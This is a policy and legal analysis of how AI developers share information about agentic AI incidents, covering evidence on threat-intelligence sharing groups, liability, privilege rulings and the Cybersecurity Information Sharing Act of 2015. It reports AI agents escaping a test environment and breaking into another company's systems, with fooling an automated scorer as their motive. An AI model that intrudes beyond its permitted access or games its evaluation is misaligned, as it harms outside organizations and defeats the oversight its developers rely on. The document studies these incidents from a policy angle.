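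Paying more did not buy much better coverage. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors of threat intelligence, in a market where subscriptions cost $100,000 or more a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators for those groups overlapped, depending on the type of indicator. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, it reached the second more than a month after the first on average, though this figure is based on only 44 indicators.

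Low overlap between sources is an argument for sharing, because each source contains information that the others lack. It also means that several sources combined may still leave out most of what is happening.

All of these data end in 2018. (Li and colleagues had found much the same pattern in 2016.) The best newer evidence is *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed about six million items from ten public sources between October 2014 and April 2023. Sharing looks faster in this study, at least for malicious web addresses. About 72% of these appeared no later than on VirusTotal, a popular service that checks files and sites with dozens of security scanners. Malware signatures were much slower to appear. Different providers still rarely had the same items, with only about 4% duplicated between them. The three studies measured different things, so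 together they do not show a clear trend.

The COVID coalition allows a more direct test of whether a sharing group adds anything. Existing defenses had already acted against 58.4% of the domains on its list when the coalition listed them, but against only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The coalition therefore gave defenders more new information when it kept to its subject.

It mostly failed to do so, partly because of its quality control. The system automatically added a domain to the list if at least ten of VirusTotal's scanners had flagged it, and dropped it if fewer than four had. Only about 5% of the domains users submitted to the closed group made it onto the list. The rule kept false alarms low, but it favored threats the industry already knew about. An AI channel that waited for independent confirmation before passing on a warning would have a worse version of this weakness,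 because often only one developer has the logs that could confirm the warning.

### Whether membership prevents breaches

There is little evidence on whether ISAC members suffer less harm, which is the most important question for anyone deciding whether to copy the model. Health-ISAC's *We found in almost every case* claims that companies with data breaches are almost never members. But if one health company in twenty belonged to the group, 95% of breached companies would be non-members even if membership had no effect. The article also calls membership a sign that a company is investing in protecting patient data, and that investment would explain a lower breach rate even if sharing made no difference.

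The nearest thing to a proper test is a study of hospitals that shared patients' health records rather than warnings about attackers. *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*, by Wattal and colleagues, followed more than 3,000 US hospitals from 2010 to 2015, some of which joined health record exchanges. It used several methods to separate the effect of joining from other differences between hospitals, and found that joining cut the likelihood of a breach by 35%. Hospitals also adopted more security software after joining, and the benefit was larger in states with security laws for such exchanges, so the requirements that came with joining may explain much of the reduction. There seems to be no comparable study of ISACs. A designer who wants the same benefit for AI should probably consider what members must do to belong as well as what they will receive.

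### Indicators and candid accounts

Sharing groups have been better at passing on indicators than candid accounts of a member's own failure. STIX, the format Jin and colleagues studied, has fields for describing an incident, the attacker's methods and the steps a defender should take, but people rarely used them. More than 90% of the shared items were malware signatures or web addresses, and only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule for detecting an attack. In Bouwman and colleagues' interviews with 14 users of paid threat intelligence, a bank analyst said that a colleague at another bank would send a few indicators or a short write-up because nobody has time for more.

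Another part of the explanation is that an indicator describes the attacker, while an account of what went wrong describes the member. Companies can also automate the sharing of indicators. The electricity sector's ISAC manages a program that looks for malicious activity on utilities' systems, and once a utility has joined, its staff don't have to decide each time whether to share. A program like this could not have reported that OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue on June 27.

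Researchers mostly see public and commercial data, so this evidence misses anything members admit to each other in meetings and on private calls. Those exchanges may well be franker than the data researchers can get. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed the leader of a threat intelligence team at an oil and gas company, who often heard about threats from other companies in the sector before paid vendors reported them.

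Some members have also clearly shared information about their own incidents. After criminals stole card data from the payment processor Heartland, the company used a council of payment processors within FS-ISAC to give competitors the malicious code from the attack in 2009. Heartland had already disclosed the breach publicly, so it had less to hide, and the code revealed more about the attack than about the company's failings. Still, Heartland gave direct competitors useful information from the worst event in its history.

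Nuclear power is a harder case for the claim. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and circulates lessons from mishaps at one plant to the others. Operators have a strong reason to cooperate, since a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. They also know that inspectors will visit and that a government regulator backs the institute. In aviation, pilots and other staff report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report in time. Both systems push people to share failures or protect them when they do, rather than relying on companies simply to volunteer their failures to competitors.

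Sometimes an outsider who helped respond to an incident can publish an account of it. According to GAO, the agency CISA worked on a break-in at a defense company from November 2021 to January 2022. In October 2022 it published an advisory on the attackers' techniques and how to detect them, without naming the company. This gave other companies a useful account without the victim having to write one, but it came about nine months later and concentrated on what the attackers did.

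So the claim accurately describes what voluntary groups do by default, but the exceptions suggest that a group's designer can change this. AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' reasons to cooperate, because one bad incident could bring new restrictions on all of them, but they do not yet have an equivalent of the nuclear inspections.

### What happened when federal money ran out

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves US state and local governments. It had received federal support since 2005 and gave its members many free services, including a center that monitored their systems for attacks. In March 2025 the federal government canceled part of the funding. The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the MS-ISAC, temporarily paid for the affected services itself, according to its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. The remaining federal agreement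 expired on September 30. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) put the total cut at $10 million.

The MS-ISAC lost thousands of members after it switched to paid membership, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost what a state official called "a shared operating picture". Kentucky left because it decided membership was not worth the price. Colorado and Michigan also left. But eleven states had committed to statewide memberships by February 2026, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026).

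The fees were not high by corporate standards. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the lowest was $1,495 a year, after a $500 increase, for members with budgets under $25 million. But a small town may have no security budget, and small towns are among the members least able to afford to monitor their own systems. When a state cancels a membership that covers its towns, the towns lose access even if they valued it.

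The operator, the Center for Internet Security, says in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that the service itself did not suffer. It acknowledges that staff cuts hurt its analysis at first, but says that automation and fewer requests from federal agencies made up for this. It was trying to sell memberships at the time. Even if its reports are as good as it says, the members who left no longer receive them.

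Frontier developers could pay for a sharing channel many times over, so a similar cut would not exclude them. But a company that an AI agent happens to hit will not have bought a membership in advance, so a channel that relies on paid memberships will miss it. Public money can also disappear quickly, as only about half a year passed between the first and last cuts to the MS-ISAC's funding.

### A handful of developers

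An AI arrangement would begin with a few companies that compete for the same customers, instead of thousands of banks or hospitals. With so few companies, a victim with an unexplained hostname could send a matching request to every major developer in an afternoon. The people responsible could also know each other personally, and nearly everyone GAO interviewed thought such relationships helped.

Anonymity is much harder to preserve among AI developers than among banks, where removing the bank's name from a report usually hides the source. With five developers, each of the other four would have at least a one-in-four chance of guessing the source, and details such as the evaluation vendor or the agent's tools would often identify it. The other developers would need those same details to check their own tests, so an intermediary could withhold them only by making the report less useful.

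Withholding a report also does more harm in AI than in cybersecurity, because nobody else can report what a developer leaves out about its own agent. Many people can see the same malicious website, so ten active users could supply most of the COVID coalition's submissions. Similarly, if one bank doesn't report a phishing campaign, another probably will. An arrangement for AI therefore can't rely on a few generous contributors, as most sharing groups do.

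The victims could come from any sector. If an agent enters the systems of a bank or hospital, that organization may already belong to an ISAC that knows whom to call there on a weekend. Such a contact could have helped Anthropic when it was trying to reach the third organization in July. But many small companies don't belong to an ISAC, and since 2025 many local governments haven't either.

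## Listing the legal risks of speaking candidly

Members of sharing groups rarely describe their own failures to each other, partly because of legal advice. A lawyer reviewing a developer's draft warning about an agentic AI incident will ask who could sue over the event, whether anyone committed a crime, and how an opponent could use the warning. The lawyer will also have smaller questions about investors, customers, contracts and competition law. The answers here come mostly from US law because most of the developers are American.

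### Civil claims by affected organizations

If a developer's AI agent enters an organization's systems, the organization can sue the developer for negligence. It must show that the developer owed it a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching that duty. Many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which weakens the case of a victim whose main loss was a week of staff time. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime statute, also lets victims sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating. The developer carries most of this risk, but an evaluation vendor that left a test environment open could face claims from both the victim and the developer. The victim's customers may also sue the victim.

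Hugging Face showed little interest in a legal fight. On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models without the usual safety filters. A company that hosts AI models has good reason to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI, but a hospital would not. Juries may also be getting less forgiving of technology companies. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict that held Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. That case concerned harm to users, so it is only a loose guide to what a company with a compromised server could win.

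The risk of a negligence claim affects how a developer describes past events. Negligence law generally holds a company responsible only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. In July OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", which helps its defense, but its August account of alerts in May, June and early July would help a plaintiff. Developers who receive a candid warning can no longer say they had no reason to expect the same failure, so a cautious lawyer may object to receiving such warnings as well as to sending them.

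### Computer-crime law and the question of intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorization. That describes the campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers directed the model at their targets. The Act is hard to apply to the July break-in, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face, and prosecutors cannot charge a model.

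A court would have to find that a person had the intent, or conclude that there was no crime. That person could be among the staff who launched the test, the managers who approved it with safeguards off, or the responders who let it continue. If the agent is just a tool, its operator is responsible for what the operator meant it to do. But courts often infer intent from knowledge, and a company that runs its agents when it is practically certain they will break into other systems looks much like one that wants them to. Knowing that agents have misused an internal server falls short of being practically certain that they will break into other systems, or of wanting them to. Courts have not settled how these ideas apply to a model that acts unprompted.

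Prosecutors seem unlikely to charge a developer over a real accident. However, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were involved, and according to The Record, it was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint. A victim suing under the same statute also has to show that someone broke it, so intent matters in civil cases too. A vendor whose staff set up the test faces much the same risk as the developer, while the victim faces almost none.

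The riskiest fact for a developer to disclose, legally, is when someone knew about the problem. Describing what the agent did carries less legal risk than saying which team saw it outside its limits and what that team did next. OpenAI published the May sighting and the decision to let the June run continue, but not who knew about the sighting. Other developers need those details to check whether their own staff would pass on such a warning.

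### How opponents can use a company's own words

US evidence law lets a party use its opponent's statements against it, even when the hearsay rule would keep out the same words from someone else. This covers a blog post, a notice to a victim or an email to another developer. Courts treat repairs more gently. A plaintiff generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the company had been negligent. A lawyer therefore has less reason to cut the list of new safeguards than the explanation of why the old ones failed. The August report from OpenAI fits this pattern, with about seven of its 37 pages on the plan of action and about three on the initial response. (A company might divide a report this way for innocent reasons, of course.)

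Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* predicts that regulators and private plaintiffs will ask for an incident report first. Shareholders could then request it, using their right under Delaware law to inspect company records when looking for grounds to sue directors. Confidential sharing does not remove the risk. In Global Finance's *Cybersecurity Data Sharing Faces Liability Deadline* (2026), a lawyer at Jones Day advises companies to assume that regulators, litigants and insurers could obtain whatever they share.

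Public statements are the easiest for a plaintiff to use because getting them takes no court order. When the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, the complaint alleged the company's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief".

The clearest example is the lawsuit that Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

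In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs build much of their case from the defendants' own warnings. The complaint quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, quotes Elon Musk on "civilization destruction," and cites the estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a roughly 25% chance that things go very badly. It then adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The warnings help the plaintiffs argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems and continue anyway.

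The suit shows that opponents will use developers' candid statements against them, but it does not yet show that a court will give those statements much weight. Most of the statements it quotes are general forecasts, which a developer could stop making without withholding anything from a victim. The complaint also opens with the July break-in and lists four other incidents, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It cites news organizations for those four. Some of the stories may rest on what the companies told reporters, but keeping quiet would not reliably have kept the incidents out of the complaint.

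### Legal privilege and the Capital One ruling

Lawyers use legal privilege to keep an honest internal account from an opponent. In the US, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with a consultant who helps the lawyer give it. Work-product protection covers documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation.

Neither rule protects the underlying facts from disclosure. A plaintiff can still obtain an agent's logs, and usually the messages that staff wrote while doing their ordinary jobs. After a 2015 breach, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from the two previous years. The court did not allow this because the audits were a normal part of Premera's business. By the same reasoning, a developer could hardly claim privilege for its routine safety tests, or for the advice its on-call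 staff gave on June 27 to let the test continue.

The dispute is usually over the report that outside investigators write after a breach. The leading case concerns the US bank Capital One, which confirmed on July 19, 2019 that an intruder had accessed its data. The bank hired outside lawyers the next day, and together they signed an agreement with Mandiant, a security firm the bank had retained before the breach. The terms were the same as in Mandiant's January 2019 contract with the bank, except that Mandiant would now work under the lawyers' direction and deliver its findings to them, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *District court finds cybersecurity forensics report is not protected work product*.

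Customers sued Capital One after a data breach and asked for Mandiant's report on it. A magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over in May 2020, and a district judge upheld the order on June 25 (National Law Review, *District court decides Capital One forensic report dispute*, 2020). To withhold the report, the bank had to show that without the litigation, nobody would have prepared it in substantially the same form (Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* sets out the test). It failed, largely because it had already arranged for Mandiant to do the same work after any breach. Besides the lawyers, the report had also gone to numerous employees, the board, four federal regulators and the bank's external auditor, according to LexBlog.

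JD Supra's *Capital One court sends mixed signals* notes that hiring investigators before a breach is prudent, but under the ruling it can make their findings harder to keep confidential afterward. Circulating the findings widely has a similar effect, although the people who need to fix the problem are often outside the legal department.

Changing the paperwork does not solve the problem. After a breach, the law firm Clark Hill argued that it had run two investigations, one for business and one for litigation. In January 2021 a court found that Clark Hill had "papered the arrangement" to avoid disclosure, according to Clifford Chance's *New federal district court decision continues trend* (2021). Clark Hill had hired the investigator after discovering the breach and placed the work under outside counsel, but it seemed to have no other source for its understanding of what happened (Alston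 & Bird, 2021).

Courts sometimes let companies keep such reports confidential. In 2015, one protected a report that the retailer Target had commissioned for its lawyers, because a separate investigation served the payment card companies. But *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) lists further rulings against confidentiality in 2021 and 2023, and reports two lawyers' advice to assume that no privilege covers communications with a forensic firm. The rulings came from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other courts, so a company cannot know in advance how a judge will rule.

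### Investigators told not to write things down

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) has the best evidence on how lawyers respond. It draws on 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each, held between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, among others. Participants were uncomfortable with recording, so one researcher took notes. The researchers later sent all participants a summary of the findings to check, and coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

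All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator said lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Several lawyers said they had changed their practice after the Capital One case. One used to get a written report about 75% of the time and now went without one at least 75% of the time.

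When lawyers do want a report, they help write it. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a server vulnerable. Another lawyer would ask to keep recommendations out of the report, because the client might adopt three of nine and then suffer a breach that one of the other six would have prevented. Lawyers were most willing to commission a report when the client had behaved well, so the worst failures were the least documented.

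Most of the investigators thought that giving advice only in speech harmed the companies themselves. Spoken advice is lost when the staff who heard it leave. Technical employees also find it harder to get money for a repair that no outside expert has recommended in writing. Some investigators said that routing requests through lawyers slowed their work, and one warned that evidence could disappear in the meantime. Many lawyers replied that spoken advice was enough, though several of their colleagues disagreed.

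Outsiders learned even less. Insurers often pay for the investigation, but they almost never received anything in writing. An insurance broker said lawyers would show slides but forbid photographs of them. One law firm answered regulators' questions only by phone. A lawyer who favored sharing indicators said opposing counsel had refused to provide them. Lawyers are therefore cautious even about technical facts that privilege does not cover.

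Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews cannot establish how common each practice is. They did not interview companies' in-house general counsel, who might have described more willingness to write things down. Some interviewees also suspected that law firms specializing in breaches exaggerate the importance of privilege because it keeps them in charge. But the lawyers were describing instructions they gave, and the investigators who received such instructions confirmed their accounts.

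These lawyers were mostly advising companies that someone else had attacked. A developer whose own agent broke into another company has more to fear from a written explanation, so its lawyers have a stronger reason to prevent one. The developer also has more to lose by sharing one, because disclosure to some recipients can end the explanation's legal protection.

| Who receives a protected report | Attorney-client privilege | Work-product protection |
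|---|---|---|
| Another developer | Probably ends, unless the two share a common legal interest | Probably survives if the two are not opponents |
| Affected organization | Probably ends | Probably ends, since the organization may sue |
| Regulator or police | Courts disagree | Courts disagree |

Some statutes, including CISA 2015, make exceptions. Where no exception applies, a developer takes the greatest legal risk when it shares with the affected organization, which often needs the explanation most. The developer can reduce this risk by sending logs, indicators and times instead of its investigators' conclusions. These are enough for a victim that has to find stolen credentials, but not for another developer that wants to know why the safeguards failed.

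OpenAI seems to have found a middle course between candor and confidentiality. Its report says that it retained outside experts to assist its lawyers, the usual arrangement for claiming privilege, yet it published 37 pages. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes the report as an in-depth technical breakdown of what the agents did. A company can publish such an account and still try to keep the experts' analysis confidential. As Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees', whereas METR's account did quote the models. OpenAI also kept its own investigation outside the scope of METR's review, as a lawyer worried about losing privilege would have done.

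### Investors, customers and vendors

Securities law can both compel and discourage disclosure. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule giving listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule concerns harm to a company's own systems and information, so it fits a listed victim better than a developer whose agent damaged someone else's systems. One break-in during a test is also probably not material to a company of Meta's size. Investors can sue over misleading statements, which makes a confident early account risky. Employees who learn of a serious incident through a private channel may also be unable to trade the affected company's shares until the news is public.

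A company preparing to sell shares has to describe its risks frankly, and others can then quote the description. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock offering that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The Public Citizen complaint cited the passage two days later. A lawyer would still advise including it, because leaving out a known risk would expose Anthropic to legal claims from its investors.

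Breach-notification laws mainly impose duties on the victim. Every US state has one, and they generally require the organization that owns certain personal data to tell people when an intruder has obtained it. Anthropic's model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data at one organization. If those rows included personal details covered by these laws, Anthropic's warning could have meant that the organization had to notify people and possibly face lawsuits. The developer's logs may show exactly which records the agent read, so a victim's lawyer may be unsure whether to ask for them. They could confirm that the victim has to notify people, or show that the agent read nothing sensitive. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, state laws require companies to disclose only limited information, so a notice that meets the legal minimum may include little about the cause.

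Vendors also risk breaching their contracts, which commonly forbid them to reveal what they learn from a client unless the law requires it. That exception does not cover voluntary warnings. If the contracts of Irregular, the vendor in both the Anthropic and Meta incidents, followed this pattern, it might have needed Anthropic's permission before telling Meta what had gone wrong. It could perhaps have told Meta to check its internet settings without naming anyone. A breach of contract is a modest risk compared with a victim's lawsuit, but a vendor with only a few large clients will not want to take it. Developers can remove this obstacle by writing an exception for incident warnings into the contract in advance.

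### Antitrust limits on talk among rivals

US antitrust law prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging sensitive business information can be evidence of such an agreement. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce the law, said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that this information is usually technical and quite different from prices, output or business plans.

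The agencies have since withdrawn broader guidance that lawyers relied on. In 2023 they withdrew health-care policy statements that had described conditions for exchanging information safely. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration among competitors, without replacing them at the time. Neither decision revoked the 2014 statement, but its reasoning covers a stolen credential better than an account of how an unreleased model behaves, because such an account may reveal what a rival is building and when it might be ready.

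Developers bear the legal risk of speaking candidly, and they have already been sued over a public conversation about safety. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business responded favorably the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers filed a proposed class action against the four companies, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that the exchange amounted to an agreement to slow development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable.

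The executives disagreed about how much the law limited them. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

The subscribers are challenging an alleged agreement about the pace of development, which is far from exchanging warnings or sending a matching request. The risk grows if developers respond to an incident by jointly deciding to delay a release or stop a type of test. A lawyer would let them share the technical facts but tell each company to decide for itself what to do next. That advice does little to hinder the search for victims, but it makes a coordinated response to a shared danger harder.

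### Whether liability is what keeps companies quiet

The study by Schwarcz and colleagues is good evidence that fear of lawsuits changes what companies write down, because lawyers described the change and linked it to particular rulings. It is weaker evidence that this fear explains why victims of AI agents learned of the incidents so late.

In the two best-documented cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew there was a victim. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Once OpenAI and Anthropic knew, both began telling victims within about three days. Legal protection would therefore have saved at most a few days in either case, while searching the logs earlier could have saved weeks or months.

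Liability could still discourage companies from looking for problems. One lawyer in the study told assessors to leave an alarming pre-breach security assessment in draft. But most interviewees thought companies gained far more from testing their defenses than they risked in court. There is no public evidence that legal concerns kept Anthropic or OpenAI from looking.

Reputational risk is harder to separate from liability, because the same admission can lose a customer and help a plaintiff. Lawyers in the study also worried about regulatory investigations and leaks to the public. They responded to ransomware attacks with much the same secrecy, although lawsuits over those attacks were less common. Some of the secrecy is probably habit, and it might continue even after the legal risk that first justified it is gone.

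Trade secrets are a narrower reason for developers to withhold information. In December 2025 xAI, Musk's AI company, sued to block a California law requiring developers to describe their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The law requires only a "high-level summary" and does not specify how detailed this must be, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. A developer willing to sue over that would probably resist giving a rival the full record of an unreleased model's behavior. But a developer can tell a hospital which of the hospital's accounts an agent used without revealing anything about how the model was trained.

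## What the existing statutes protect, and whether they worked

A developer that decides to send a warning despite these risks has one main federal statute to rely on. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) lets companies share certain information about cyber threats with each other and with the government, and bars lawsuits over that sharing. Congress wrote it with outside attacks on companies in mind. CISA 2015 does not specifically address AI (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026), so whether it applies to an agentic AI incident depends on how a court would read definitions that are more than ten years old.

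### What the Act covers

The Act protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one or of defeating a security control, a method of gaining unauthorized remote access, or the harm from an incident, including a description of the stolen information. The definition also covers "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", unless another law prohibits disclosing it. This is much broader than the usual sense of indicators as hostnames and file hashes.

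A defensive measure is an action, procedure, technique or other means of detecting, preventing or mitigating a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. One example is a rule for spotting a particular intrusion. The definition excludes measures that damage or break into other people's systems.

A company may share both kinds of information with any other company or with the government, despite any other law, if its purpose is to protect computer systems or the information on them. It must first remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat, if it knows that the information identifies a specific person. For example, it can leave in the username of a stolen account but must remove the names of unrelated customers from the same log. This rule seems to have worked. *IC OIG's Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2025)*,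 which combines reviews by the inspectors general of seven federal bodies, found no known harm to anyone's privacy from federal activities under the Act in 2023 and 2024.

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* requires the recipient to obey any lawful limits that the sender places on further sharing. This gives some legal force to Traffic Light Protocol labels, which are otherwise only a convention. A developer holding another developer's report labeled red would therefore have a legal reason, as well as a social one, not to warn the hospital named in it.

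In return, companies get five main protections.

| Subject | What the Act provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss claims over sharing or receiving the information | Covers sharing with the government mainly when it goes through the Department of Homeland Security's system |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange the information and help each other investigate a threat | Excludes prices, customer lists and future competitive plans |
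| Legal privilege and trade secrets | Giving the information to the federal government does not waive them | No equivalent for giving it to another company |
| Public-records requests | Government bodies must withhold the information | Does not stop a plaintiff from asking the company for it |
| Regulation | Government bodies may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities | It may still inform new cybersecurity rules |

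The antitrust exemption is the most useful of these for a group of AI developers. It is law, whereas the 2014 policy statement only gave two agencies' views, and it covers assistance as well as documents. Engineers from two developers could spend a day comparing logs of a break-in, but they could not use the meeting to discuss when either company planned to release its next model.

The privilege rule helps less. A developer keeps its claim to privilege when it sends protected material to the federal government, but the ordinary rules on waiver apply if it sends the same material to the affected organization or another developer.

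The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, also explicitly leaves contracts in force, so an evaluation vendor that has promised a client confidentiality can't use the Act to get out of that promise. The Act creates no duty to share information, warn anyone or act on a warning, and a company faces no liability under it for not participating.

### Protection for sharing, not for the incident

The bar on lawsuits applies to claims "for the sharing or receipt" of the information. Suppose OpenAI sent Hugging Face a list of credentials that OpenAI's agents had stolen. Nobody could successfully sue OpenAI for sending the list, but the Act would give OpenAI no defense if Hugging Face sued over the break-in.

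Hugging Face could probably also use the list as evidence. The Congressional Research Service counts protection from disclosure in court proceedings among the benefits that would end with the Act, but the Act has no general rule keeping shared information out of a civil case. The closest provisions concern public records and privilege, and a plaintiff can get around the public records provision by demanding the document from the company that wrote it.

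Likewise, nobody can sue a developer for receiving a warning, and the Act gives the developer no new duty to respond. But if it does nothing and its agents later break into a hospital, the hospital can still sue over the break-in and cite the warning as evidence.

A developer takes on further risk when it shares with the government. Under the U.S. Code, federal agencies can use the information to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including offenses under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The limit on regulators also protects only "lawful activities", and a regulator could argue that breaking into someone else's servers is not lawful. Both provisions are less of a concern for victims of ordinary cyberattacks, who did not break into anyone's servers.

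The Act therefore deals with the smaller legal risks. It prevents a customer from suing over the inclusion of its data in a shared log, and a subscriber from claiming that an exchange of hostnames was a conspiracy. It does little to limit the victim's negligence claim or the use of the developer's own statements to support that claim.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face needed to exchange

The Act applies only if the July break-in involved a "cybersecurity threat". The definition requires an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security of a system or its data. It doesn't require intent to harm. Two terms in the list of indicators contain the word "malicious", but the Act defines both by what the method does, without requiring ill will. The break-in therefore probably qualifies, even though prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone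 at OpenAI had criminal intent. A skeptic could argue that only a person can make an "effort", but that reading would also exclude a computer worm that spreads beyond its author's control, which Congress can hardly have wanted.

The next question is which pieces of information count.

| Information | Closest statutory category | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in JFrog's Artifactory | Security vulnerability | Almost certainly |
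| Hostname of OpenAI's server | Unauthorized remote access, or another attribute of the threat | Probably |
| Which credentials the agents stole | Harm from an incident | Probably |
| Commands the agents ran at Hugging Face | Method of defeating a security control | Probably |
| That OpenAI's models were responsible | Another attribute of the threat | Probably |
| Monitoring that would have caught the agents | Defensive measure | Probably |
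| Misconfigured test settings | Vulnerability in a process or procedure | Doubtful |
| The models' written reasoning | Method of defeating a control, or another attribute of the threat | Some passages |
| How OpenAI trained the models | Vulnerability in software | Doubtful |
| How staff handled the early alerts | Vulnerability in a procedure | Doubtful |

The hostname is a good example of what Congress meant the Act to cover. It helped identify where the intrusion came from, and it named a server rather than a person, so Hugging Face would have had no personal information to remove. The company could have sent it to every major developer as a matching request, and the Act would have protected both Hugging Face and the developers that received it.

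The Act's protection is a little less certain for OpenAI's answer that its own models were probably responsible, because the list of indicators does not include an intruder's identity. However, another part of the Act allows agencies to use shared information to identify a threat, "including the source". This suggests that Congress considered the source one of a threat's attributes.

The word "necessary" matters for credentials. Hugging Face had to know which ones to replace, and OpenAI could identify them by naming the accounts or giving the last few characters of each token. Sending working tokens to other developers would be harder to justify, because those developers could investigate without them.

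Test settings are harder to classify. A vulnerability can be an attribute of a "process, or procedure" that helps someone defeat a security control, and a control can be a management practice or software. An error that lets an agent get past a network restriction fits these definitions quite well. But in the incidents at Anthropic, a misunderstanding with Irregular had left internet access open, so there was arguably no control for the model to defeat. A court might find that the vendor's setup was supposed to be the control, or that the open connection was simply part of how the test was built.

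A model's written reasoning has to be assessed passage by passage. A passage in which an agent works out how to get past a login describes a method of defeating a control. Wijk and colleagues found that fooling the automated scorer was the main reason for the attack, so passages in which agents discuss how to do that describe a motive. A motive may be an attribute of the threat, but Hugging Face could secure its systems without knowing it. Another developer would probably find the motive more useful than the method, since its own models may have learned to pursue the same goal. A developer that shared all 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board would also share much that is not necessary to describe the threat.

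The argument for protecting training history may not persuade a judge. A model is software, and a tendency to look for ways around restrictions is an attribute that could help defeat a security control. Under a literal reading of the definition, that tendency is a vulnerability, and the training that produced it is part of the vulnerability's description. The definition does not specify whose software must have the flaw. But "vulnerability" normally means a weakness in the system under attack, and a judge may not want to extend it to a trait of the attacker. Details of how a developer trained an unreleased model may also resemble the future competitive plans that the antitrust exemption excludes.

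The same literal reading would cover OpenAI's handling of the June 27 alert, because a procedure that lets on-call staff continue a test after such an alert could help agents defeat a control. But this reading would make almost any management failure a cyber threat indicator, which is a reason to doubt that a court would accept it.

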